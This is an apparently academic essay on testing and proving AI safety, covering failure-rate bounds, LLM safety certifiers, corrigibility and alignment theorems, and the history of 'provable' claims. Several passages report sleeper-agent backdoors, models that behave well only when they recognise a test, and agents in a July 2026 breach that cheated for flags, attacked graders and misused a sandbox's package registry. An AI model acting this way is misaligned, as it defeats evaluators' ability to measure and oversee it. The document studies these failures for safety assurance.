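If k of n trials fail, testers can bound the failure rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, introduced in 1934. Its upper end is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still be reasonably likely, and its lower end is the lowest rate at which k or more would be. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works for small samples and rare failures. One overspent month in a thousand, rather than none, raises the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit from 0.30 to 0.47 per cent. With no failures, the lower end is always zero, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls trivial because it rules out no failure rate.

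These intervals assume that testers fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a developer needs 299 clean tasks in a row to support a failure-rate limit of 1 per cent, and restarts the count after every failure. A system that fails on exactly 1 per cent of tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, so it will eventually pass.

Testing by betting produces limits that stay valid however often the developer looks at the results. To test whether the failure rate is at least 1 per cent, the developer starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets half of it on the success of each task. The odds are those that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, so each success adds about 0.5 per cent to the capital and each failure halves it. If every task really has at least a 1 per cent chance of failing, the capital is not expected to grow, and the chance that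 it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the capital reaches 20. This takes 595 successful tasks if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 138 more. Betting the whole capital each time would need only 299 successful tasks, as in the ordinary rule, but a single failure would end the test.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use a certificate of this kind for groups of agents, and report an error rate of at most 4.71 per cent at every permitted bet size. The method does not require independent tasks, because it uses each task's chance of failure given everything that happened before. However, the result is useful later only if the failure rate is stable. If the rate varies, reaching 20 is evidence only that it was below 1 per cent on some tasks.

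### Certifiers for language models

Several recent systems apply these methods to language models. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) present C³LLM, which bounds the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic reply, such as instructions for making a toxin. For each of 68 harmful goals, they collected 100 related questions and defined rules for combining them into conversations. Under one rule, the next question is closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and usually further from it if the model refuses. They drew 50 conversations for each combination of goal and rule, used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and computed Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals.

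*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions of inputs and drawing independent samples from them. The inputs can include images, so the researchers also tested models on scenes from a driving simulator.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe BEAVER, a method that calculates bounds on the probability that a language model's reply will pass an automatic check, instead of estimating it from sampled replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and runs the check on each finished one. If replies with a total probability of 0.60 have passed and replies with a total of 0.25 have failed, the probability of passing lies between 0.60 and 0.75. The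 bounds are valid at every stage and have no sampling error.

| Work | What it bounds | Inputs | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Chance of a catastrophic reply during a conversation | Conversations built from questions about chemical, biological and cybercrime goals | For cybercrime, with random questions and some added jailbreaks (text meant to defeat safety training), median intervals of 72.1 to 93.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0 to 7.1 per cent for Amazon's Nova Premier |
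| Chaudhary and colleagues | Chance of a correct answer | 200 simulated driving scenes for each test | For right turns, Qwen2-VL-7B is correct 78 to 88 per cent of the time in clear weather and 3 to 10 per cent in heavy rain |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Chance that a reply to one prompt passes a check, and the share of prompts on which that chance is too low | 300 prompts for each task, with adversarial instructions | For each of five open models, at least 42 per cent of such prompts carry more than a 10 per cent chance of an address from a leaked email collection |

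The intervals are sound for the distributions the researchers defined, but can be easy to misread. Nova Premier's interval is exactly what 50 conversations without a failure produce. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent by the same method would take about 370 conversations without a failure for each combination of goal and rule. The intervals also account only for sampling error, so any mistakes by the judging model carry over into the result.

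The question was whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes, so a model that wrongly answered no would leave the car waiting. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the failures in heavy rain as unsafe. Waiting is a serious fault, but a different one from turning into an obstacle.

In BEAVER's tests, a prompt counts as "safe" if its replies pass the check at least 90 per cent of the time, so up to one reply in ten may still fail. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. For Qwen3-4B, which had the fewest risky prompts on that task, it classed 54 of 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible replies grows rapidly with length. An agent that writes thousands of tokens and reacts to its tools is therefore well beyond what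 the experiments covered. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, which outside users of a closed model usually cannot obtain.

### Where the assumptions fail for agents

Butler and Finelli explain that a faulty program fails when an input triggers the fault, so its failure rate depends on the inputs as much as on the program. In a simulation where the purchasing agents always act one after another, the original ledger design would never overspend, however many months the manager ran. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives an upper limit on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses, and states that the test attacks must be drawn independently from the distribution of attacks the limit covers. The method also keeps the examples used for certification separate from those used to write the guardrail's instructions, since a guardrail tuned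 on its own test would look better than it is.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If one invoice wording in ten million makes the furniture agent pay a stranger, testing randomly chosen invoices will almost never reveal it, but a fraudster who finds the wording can use it every day. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by including conversations in which the attacker adapts to refusals. Their limits still apply only to attackers who follow the specified rules, and a more skilful attacker may succeed more often.

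Agents also change after testing. BEAVER's guarantees hold for the exact weights it examined, and an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and memory, so each update may require new tests. Even without updates, an agent may fail more often late in a long task, when its working memory is full of old messages. Butler and Finelli point out that testers need even more tests when the failure rate changes during a mission, because they have to estimate it at each point.

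Trials are also often not independent, and not only because agents copy one another. Suppose all thousand simulated months use the same ten supplier scripts, and the script almost entirely determines whether the team overspends. The manager then has roughly ten independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.3 per cent to about 26 per cent. The effect can be much smaller if testers generate their tasks well. When Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed for 1.31 times the largest such effect they had measured, their guaranteed success rate changed by at most 2.69 percentage points.

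### Models that recognise a test

All these limits assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Moon and Varshney cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted bad behaviour. The behaviour survived standard safety training because the models could distinguish training from deployment. Moon and Varshney add that this ability does not weaken as models become more capable.

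The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is newer evidence that agents respond to the test itself as well as the task. According to Kang and Kim, most of the agents had already cheated to obtain the "flag", the text that counts as solving the task, and they attacked the grading software before anything else. An agent that attacks a grader has evidently detected that it is being graded. But the breach does not show a system hiding bad behaviour from its testers, because these agents behaved badly during the test.

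Such hiding could make test results misleading. Suppose the purchasing team would break a rule in 1 per cent of real months, but recognises 99.9 per cent of simulated months as simulations and behaves well in them. It would break the rule in one simulated month in 100,000, so a test of 1,000 simulated months would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no violations. Running more simulations would give a more precise estimate of the rate in simulated months, which is a thousandth of the real rate.

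The manager could instead audit a random sample of the team's real orders afterwards, so that the agents never face a separate test they could recognise. The shared ledger avoids this problem for spending, because its proof covers every request an agent can make, whatever the agent believes about its situation.

### What a clean record is worth

Kang and Kim call a system that has passed every test, but has no proof of safety, at best a "lucky guesser". The term comes from their earlier work on machine learning, where it describes a machine that reaches the right answer without a proof that it will. They accept that each passed test gives certain knowledge about that one case, but they hold that the test record gives no assurance about the next input, because safety is a claim about all inputs (a Π₁ statement) and a statement either has a proof or does not. They also reject treating the independence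 of data as an axiom, so by their standard the 3/n rule provides no assurance either.

This definition of assurance is coherent, but it does not distinguish a system that fails once in ten tasks from one that fails once in ten million, provided that both have passed their tests so far. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a similar limit and draws a more practical conclusion. A guard, in this paper, is a program that blocks or passes each output of a language model that can produce any text. If a guard never made a mistake, running it would decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Because the safety of programs is undecidable, no perfect guard exists for a policy such as "never output a program that would do harm when run". Any guard for such a policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts, because if it made only finitely many errors,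 a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections.

But errors can be infinite in number and still be rare. They might all occur in texts that no user will ever see, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. They recommend that such policies specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. They also ask developers to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectations.

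A measured failure rate can justify deployment if the firm can afford the failures. If an overspent month costs the firm 300 euros and happens in at most 0.3 per cent of months, the expected loss is less than a euro a month, which the manager can reasonably accept without a proof. If each failure instead lost 50,000 euros from the firm's account, the same rate would allow an expected loss of up to 150 euros a month and up to a 30 per cent chance of at least one such loss within ten years.

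Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the situations they cover. Empirical guarantees cover the cases somebody tested, distributional ones cover a stated distribution of inputs, and universal ones cover every possible action. This ranking is useful for comparing claims about the same property, but a universal guarantee about one property isn't always more valuable than a measured rate for another. For example, a sample of an agent's reports might show how often it misleads the manager, which a proof about the files it can open can't show.

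### Testing what a proof assumes

Testing can also check whether a formal model matches the deployed system, which a proof inside the model cannot do. Kang and Kim explain that in the July breach, the testers treated the sandbox's package registry only as a channel for downloading software. The agents could also make the registry send requests to other servers, which the tests missed because they were based on the testers' mistaken assumption. Useful tests therefore have to try things that the model treats as impossible.

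The proof for the purchasing team's ledger assumes that checking the balance and recording a reservation happen as one indivisible step. In ordinary simulations, two requests might collide only once in a hundred months, so a thousand simulated months would test the assumption about ten times. A tester who knows what the proof depends on can send the installed ledger 10,000 pairs of simultaneous requests in an afternoon. If the ledger never grants both requests when there is money for only one, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.03 per cent of collisions under those conditions. The tester should also restart a server or delay a message partway through, because the ledger may fail only then.

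The proof also assumes that money leaves the firm only through the payment tool. Each month, the manager can compare the tool's log with the bank statement, and any team payment missing from the log disproves the assumption. This comparison covers every payment from that account during the month, so it has no sampling error, but it detects such a payment only after the money has gone.

Kang and Kim note that if a system has only finitely many ways out and someone can list them, they can all be checked. The manager of a small firm with two bank accounts and three payment cards, for example, can check in a few minutes that the agents can access them only through the tool. But the check misses anything left off the list. If a forgotten company card's number is saved in a supplier's online shop, an agent could spend money without using the tool.

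## Theorems about values, corrigibility and agreement

Even if the manager finds every card and account, the agents may still pursue something other than what the manager wants. Proofs about payment tools don't address this, but a few theorems do. They use "aligned" in its strong sense, meaning that a system has the right values. Proving anything about values requires replacing them with something mathematical, such as a function that scores outcomes.

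### The best achievable welfare

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines alignment for an agent that makes decisions for a whole society. Each person has a utility function, which gives every possible state of society a number within a fixed range. A social welfare function combines these numbers into one, for example by averaging them. An agent is aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise the expected sum of future welfare, with welfare discounted by a factor γ per period.

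Since no real agent could do this perfectly, they allow some error. Write W(π, s) for the expected discounted welfare if the agent follows policy π from state s, and W\*(s) for the highest value that any policy could achieve. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, for any given state s,

W(π, s) ≥ W\*(s) − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem says that such a policy exists if the agent has an accurate enough world model, which predicts how likely each next state is after each action. Let d be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities over all states and actions, and ΔW the range of possible discounted welfare. The condition is

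d < ε²(1 − γ)⁴/(8ΔW²).

The proof constructs the policy, which simulates many futures with the world model, asks a random sample of people to rate them, and picks the action with the best estimated total.

The condition is extremely strict. If γ is 0.9 and ε is a tenth of the range, d must be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. For an event with a 50 per cent chance, the model's prediction must lie between about 49.975 and 50.025 per cent. Estimating a single probability that precisely takes millions of observations, and the theorem requires comparable accuracy for every state and action. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, d is infinite and the condition fails.

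The planner also needs far more computation than any computer can provide. For the same γ and ε, the theorem's settings require it to look at least 64 periods ahead and evaluate more than 10⁶⁰⁰ simulated situations for each decision. A more efficient planner might need fewer, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that it would still need the accurate world model. Measuring that accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities, so they suggest using a cautious estimate. They also assume that people can judge complete states of society and have preferences that never change.

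Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to serve as a primary tool for social decisions, and propose a weaker guarantee that works with any agent. A filter permits an action only if, in expectation, the best possible policy could still achieve a welfare of at least ω afterwards. This guarantee works with a less accurate model, but the model must still be fairly accurate. For example, if γ is 0.9, utilities start at zero and ω is half the maximum, then an error of more than about 2 percentage points in the model's probability for any 50-50 event makes the filter's safety margin so large that no action can pass. The guarantee also ensures only that a good future remains possible, so an agent could satisfy the filter forever by always keeping a good plan available but never carrying one out.

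### Asking an agent what it values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that could confirm an existing agent's values. They compare it to a driving test. They represent a person's values as a reward function and call an agent aligned to within ε if, from every state, its policy earns at most ε less reward than the best policy would. Exact alignment means ε is zero.

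Suppose the reward for each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as price and delivery time, and the robot uses the same features but perhaps different weights. Each of the person's preferences for one action over another sets a condition on the robot's weights. If the weights meet all these conditions, every action the robot would choose is also optimal by the person's standard. Many of the conditions are redundant, so the test needs only the few that imply the rest.

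In one example, a robot crosses an island. The person gives 50 points for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions: whether it would rather finish at the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. A second theorem shows that a tester can use two specially built environments to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many others with the same states and the same person's reward function. This requires the tester to be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

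The tests can be short because the theory assumes that the robot plans perfectly for a fixed reward function, so its answers to a few questions determine what it will do everywhere else. A robot that violated this assumption by answering both island questions with a coin toss would pass a quarter of the time.

The assumption of shared features matters just as much. Suppose the furniture agent values gifts from suppliers as well as low prices and fast delivery. If no question mentions gifts, it can answer everything correctly and still order from whichever supplier sends them. An agent that recognises the test can also give the expected answers, whatever it values.

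Observing an agent's actions cannot fully replace these assumptions. Brown and colleagues show that a test that only asks an agent which action it would take can never verify exact alignment, because an agent that chose well in one state may choose differently when it returns there. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, their best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. A test built from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate in a pilot study.

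### Advisers whose biases cancel out

It may be possible to benefit from agents even if none of them has the right values. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who takes advice from k AI systems with different goals. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the value to adviser i. The condition is that some mixture of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's:

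|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y,

where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant. Each adviser commits to a way of answering, and the user responds as well as possible. In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can do better by changing only its own strategy. If a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that perfect adviser.

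For example, suppose two advisers help the office manager choose between desks A and B. Both advisers know which is better, but the manager knows only that A is better in 60 per cent of cases. The better desk is worth 0.7 to the manager and the worse one 0.3. The maker of each desk pays one adviser, who gains 0.3 if the manager buys that desk and loses 0.3 otherwise.

| Desk bought | Better desk | Value to the manager | Value to A's adviser | Value to B's adviser |
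|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each adviser prefers its sponsor's desk even when that desk is the worse one. But in every row, the average of the two advisers' values equals the manager's value, so ε is zero and the theorem guarantees the manager 0.7. If both advisers gave useless advice, the manager would always buy A, and B's adviser would get 0.24 on average. B's adviser would raise its average to 0.64 by telling the truth, so useless advice from both is not an equilibrium. The general proof uses the same idea. When ε is zero, an outcome that is worse for the manager also lowers the weighted total of the advisers' values, so at least one adviser would gain by telling the truth.

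If the maker of A pays both advisers, every mixture of their goals has the same bias and misses the manager's values by 0.3. The theorem guarantees only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, less than the manager would get by always buying the worse desk. With useless advice, the manager always buys A and gets 0.54 on average. Each adviser gets 0.84 and would get only 0.76 by telling the truth, so neither has a reason to help. Honesty is also an equilibrium, because neither adviser can change the outcome alone if both already tell the truth, but nothing ensures that they reach it. Adding ten more advisers with the same sponsor would not improve the guarantee.

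The theorem is attractive because the user doesn't need to know the weights. But showing that suitable weights exist requires evidence about the goals of the user and all the advisers, including any goals the advisers hide. Collina and colleagues had a language model play a "human" who judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and produced up to 100 "AI" versions by rephrasing its prompt. The best mixture of these versions matched the "human" much better than any single version did. The test was biased towards the theory, because all the rephrased prompts were meant to reproduce the "human". Their comparison with real people's answers to opinion polls had a similar result and is stronger evidence.

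Neither test shows that the biases of competing companies cancel out. The companies may all want users to rely on AI advice and keep paying for it, and no mixture of their goals would remove that bias. Collina and colleagues also prove versions of their result for a less rational user and for one who tries every adviser and keeps the best, but both versions depend on the mixture condition.

### How much communication agreement needs

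*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as agreement. There are N agents, some of them human, and M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They count as agreeing when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

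*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, illustrates the process with a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Alice sends Rob a message, such as her current estimate, based on what she knows. Rob rules out every state in which she would have sent a different message, then sends a reply that Alice uses in the same way.

The main lower bound says that in some cases, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

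M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The formula supports this only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous. For the manager and three purchasing agents, with a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 106,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes, if the unstated constant is 1. To make the bound prohibitive for this team, the number of objectives would have to be astronomical, for example with a separate objective for each of the 2³⁰⁰ states that 300 yes-or-no facts can describe.

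Nayebi also gives a method that is certain to work, but its upper bound for the same team, with δ = 0.01, is more than 10²¹ messages. The gap between the two bounds is too wide for the firm to estimate how long agreement would take. In another example, two agents with limited computing power and a single objective could need a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits. This figure is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement has to be slow. Under a separate lower bound, agents who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling can take exponentially long to agree when they disagree about a very rare state. That is an obstacle if the rare state is dangerous, and Nayebi sensibly recommends concentrating on safety-critical cases.

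The definition compares the agents' estimates with one another, not with the truth. If the manager and all three agents expect a fraudulent supplier to be reliable, they agree perfectly. Agreement also does not ensure that an agent will act on the agreed values. The theory assumes that agents' messages reflect their beliefs, and to check this, the firm would need evidence other than those messages.

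### Agents that accept correction

If agreeing on many values is difficult, developers could settle for a few that most people accept. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. Its definition uses five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015: a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to get the button pressed, creates only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

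In the simplest model, the agent can act immediately and disable the off switch, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

Suppose the weights are 20, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 1 for deference and the other two choices score −1, so with a weight of 20, waiting earns 40 points more for deference. The other four scores can change the total by at most 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26 points, so an agent that maximises the total will always wait. Nayebi's first theorem is based on a more careful version of this argument and also covers truthfulness and irreversible effects.

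The argument for waiting is sound, but it depends on the agent maximising these scores. One of the scores is also always zero. The paper counts the switch as working if pressing it leads to an "off" state, but its "off" states include every state that pressing the switch can lead to, so even a disconnected switch would count as working.

Developers would have to train a system to estimate the scores, and a second theorem allows for errors in training and planning. With the weights above and the most favourable value of the remaining constant, the chance of failure is at most 0.58 times the planning error plus 2.3 times the largest error in the learned total. If planning is perfect, the learned total must be within about 0.004 points of the true one, on a scale from −39 to 27, to guarantee a chance of failure below 1 per cent. The theorem requires this accuracy in every possible history. The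 small mean-squared error mentioned in the paper's abstract would not be enough, because a learned score could be accurate on average and still reward one particular lie.

The third theorem covers several rounds and is much weaker than it looks. Its conditions can hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means that a reward in the next round counts for less than a tenth of the same reward now. The upper bound on the probability of failure then grows more than tenfold with each extra round. Over ten rounds, it is more than a billion times larger than for one, so it is vacuous unless the errors are almost zero. The theorem also guarantees a net benefit to the human if the agent's worst-case task score is at least the maximum possible score. The agent must therefore score perfectly every time, and the formula then allows no error at all.

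Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has altered. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, but Nayebi states that quick randomised checks can decide whether the chance of misbehaviour within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. If that were true in general, randomised programs could quickly solve a wide range of problems that most experts believe are hard. For example, an agent might draw 100 random bits and misbehave only if they solve a difficult puzzle. If the puzzle has one solution, the chance of misbehaviour is less than one in 10³⁰, and no feasible number of trials would distinguish this agent from a safe one.

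Nayebi proves separately that corrigibility doesn't make an agent beneficial. An agent may wait for approval before carrying out a harmful order, and a careless human may approve it. The guarantee of benefit therefore assumes a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever the available information suggests that its action would do more harm than good.

Researchers also disagree about the criteria themselves. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably satisfy all five, then describes a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than people would want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates shutdown from broader aims such as honesty and repairing safety measures. It also drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to switch it off.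 An agent that did this would break one of the criteria in Nayebi's definition.

### The "Alignment Trap"

Proofs that alignment is impossible also depend on their definitions and assumptions. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe, highly capable AI systems are so rare that training will never find one, and that nobody could verify that such a system was safe.

The claim about rarity begins with perfect safety. Let S(ε) be the set of parameter settings for which a system's error is at most ε. Yao argues that S(0) has measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has no chance of belonging to it. A further theorem is supposed to extend this result from zero tolerance to every positive tolerance. It picks a smaller tolerance δ, states that S(δ) has measure zero, and concludes that S(ε) does too because

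S(ε) ⊆ S(δ).

This inclusion is backwards. A looser tolerance admits more systems, so the paper's own definition gives S(δ) ⊆ S(ε) when δ is smaller than ε. The larger set can have positive measure even when the smaller one has measure zero. For example, suppose a system has one parameter between 0 and 1, and its error equals that parameter. Only one setting is perfect, so S(0) has measure zero, but a tenth of all settings have an error of at most 0.1.

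Yao also assumes that error changes continuously with the parameters. For an ordinary parameter space, this implies the opposite of Yao's conclusion. If any setting has an error below ε, all sufficiently similar settings do too, and together they have positive volume. Yao makes a related mistake in a separate argument about neural networks, which claims that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network over the limit. A network whose error is below the limit by some margin stays safe if the change is small enough.

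Yao's own simulation also conflicts with the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01. Another objection is that developers train systems instead of choosing their parameters at random. Yao answers that training paths almost never enter the safe set, but the paper takes this as an axiom and justifies it by assuming that the safe set is extremely thin, which has not been established for any positive tolerance.

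The argument about verification proves a valid but narrow result. The proof turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a policy that is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. Checking that the policy is always safe is then as hard as checking that the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. If the formula is false for even one of its 2ᵐ inputs, the policy's error is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ.

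Yao's proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, so the region it covers shrinks as systems become more complex. This contradicts Yao's claim that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. That tolerance is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a computer can then check all of the inputs, since there are at most 537 million. For larger m, the proof doesn't apply to that tolerance, and by the 3/n rule, about three billion random tests without a failure would support the limit.

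Yao also makes a less technical argument, the "Enumeration Paradox". Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule for complex behaviour, but Yao argues that they would need examples covering all those rules to teach a system to be safe. Yao overlooks that machine learning can generalise beyond its examples, though not always correctly. Yao is right, however, that nobody can specify an instruction such as "be helpful" for every situation. The purchasing team's budget rule avoids this difficulty because the ledger enforces it without any training.

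## What the word "provable" should require

An advertiser could call both the ledger's budget rule and the corrigibility theorem "provable", although the rule concerns software that a firm can install and the theorem concerns an idealised agent. Makers of chips, encryption and server software have used proofs to sell products since the 1980s. Their disputes with customers and critics help show what a seller should have to state before using the word.

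### A microprocessor sold as proved correct

VIPER was a microprocessor for uses in which a fault could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactors. Three researchers at a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence designed it in the mid-1980s with verification in mind. They described it at four levels, from top to bottom: a specification of what each instruction should do, two more detailed models (the major-state machine and the block model), and the logic gates. If every level correctly implements the one above it, the gates carry out the instructions as specified.

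A 1988 advertisement for the VIPER microprocessor offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA commissioned a review of that claim, published as *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991).

| Link | What existed |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state machine | A complete machine-checked proof of more than a million steps |
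| Top-level specification to block model | An unfinished proof; the designers inspected the remaining results and found no obvious errors |
| Block model to gates | Simulation, with no proof that the test patterns covered every case, and a hand translation between two languages |

The one complete proof was not a step towards verifying the gates, because the later work on the block model bypassed the major-state machine. It also covered little. Avra Cohn, who did the proofs at Cambridge, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the same formula represented the chip's arithmetic unit at both levels, so the proof did not check any arithmetic. The top-level specification left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or the memory fails to respond, and nobody had proved that its addition operation correctly added either signed or unsigned numbers.

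Brock and Hunt called the claims of formal verification "unfounded", though they accepted that engineers had simulated the chip extensively and checked it informally. In Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, a defence minister states that nobody had found an error in the design. The dispute was therefore about whether the evidence amounted to a proof. According to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), Charter Technologies, a small firm with a licence to develop software for VIPER, issued a writ against the ministry in January 1991. The firm alleged that the design had not been proven and that it had wasted money and staff time as a result. It stopped trading in May and dropped the case. VIPER had other commercial problems. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, it was too simple and slow for many uses, and customers preferred familiar chips even with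 known bugs.

The designers had been more careful than the advertisers, and their main paper made clear that part of the chain was unfinished. Cohn describes how such qualifications get lost. In a formal theorem, every assumption appears in an "if" clause, for example that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction, but a brochure can leave the clause out. Cohn therefore wanted people to name the level, as in "verified at the major-state level", and never to write "verified" alone.

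In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, the project leader conceded that nobody could strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device. By then, the team had repeated most of the low-level checks with a new method that depended less on human diligence. The ministry's 1991 standard for safety-critical software still favoured fully formal proof in the most crucial applications.

### Whether a proof should persuade anyone

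Computer scientists had been arguing about the value of such proofs for a decade. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) claimed that a proof alone does little to make mathematicians believe a theorem. They come to believe it as they explain it to colleagues, referees read it, and others reuse it, generalise it and find new proofs. Even then, mistakes survive. A published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues concluded that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would read or discuss a long verification in this way.

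A proof checker makes this argument much weaker, because people no longer have to read the steps of the proof. The argument remains strong for the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions, which people still have to read. Cohn once swapped two line names while turning a diagram of VIPER into a formula, then derived plausible-looking results from it. Only an unsystematic inspection revealed the mistake. A widely used specification, such as a published data format, gets something like the scrutiny that mathematicians give a theorem, but one that a vendor writes for a single product may get almost none.

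*Letter to the Editor*, a retrospective comment on one of the replies to De Millo and colleagues, objects that they offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though it concedes that there were quite a few of them.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can completely guarantee what a running program will do, because that is a physical process. In a later summary of the debate, Fetzer (1990) distinguished the view that proofs absolutely guarantee a program's performance from the view that they give only relative, inconclusive evidence of it.

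Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that physicists also prove theorems about models and successfully use them to predict what happens in the world. On this account, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. That seems right, and it means that any claim that a deployed system "provably" behaves a certain way depends on how well the model fits the system.

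Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, uses a specification that is always true to refute the blunter claim that program verification is impossible. Every program meets such a specification, and the proof takes one step. This answers Fetzer, but a customer would learn nothing about the program from that proof.

Some of the disagreement over VIPER was about what kind of argument counts as a proof. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof, in the logician's sense, from the rigorous argument that most mathematicians use. Either can be good evidence, but a vendor who has only a rigorous argument should not let customers assume there is a formal proof.

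### Proofs that attackers went around

In cryptography, "provable security" usually means a reduction, which is a theorem that anyone who can break a scheme, in a defined sense, could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring a large number. The theorem does not prove that the problem is hard. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised the term in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) because "proof" suggests complete certainty. They preferred the term "reductionist arguments".

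One of their examples was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption that its inventors published with a proof in 1994. Readers widely believed the proof covered attackers who can keep getting other messages decrypted while they work on the one they want. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that it did not. Other researchers then supplied a proof for OAEP used with RSA, the most common combination, so the scheme remained usable even though the original claim had been too broad.

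A correct reduction can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose factoring a key takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the reduction turns an attack of t steps into a factoring method of 2⁷⁰ × t steps. The theorem then excludes only attacks with fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps, which an ordinary laptop can run in seconds. In a follow-up paper, Koblitz and Menezes calculated that the guarantee for a well-known random-number generator, at one suggested setting, excluded no possible attack, because it covered only those taking less than 2⁻²⁶⁴ units of time.

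Oded Goldreich, a theorist, replied that mistakes and misreadings do not discredit the rigorous approach. Cryptographers have kept using reductions, but many now state the attacker's running time and chance of success as explicit numbers, a practice some had promoted since the 1990s. Readers can then work out whether a theorem guarantees anything at the key length they use.

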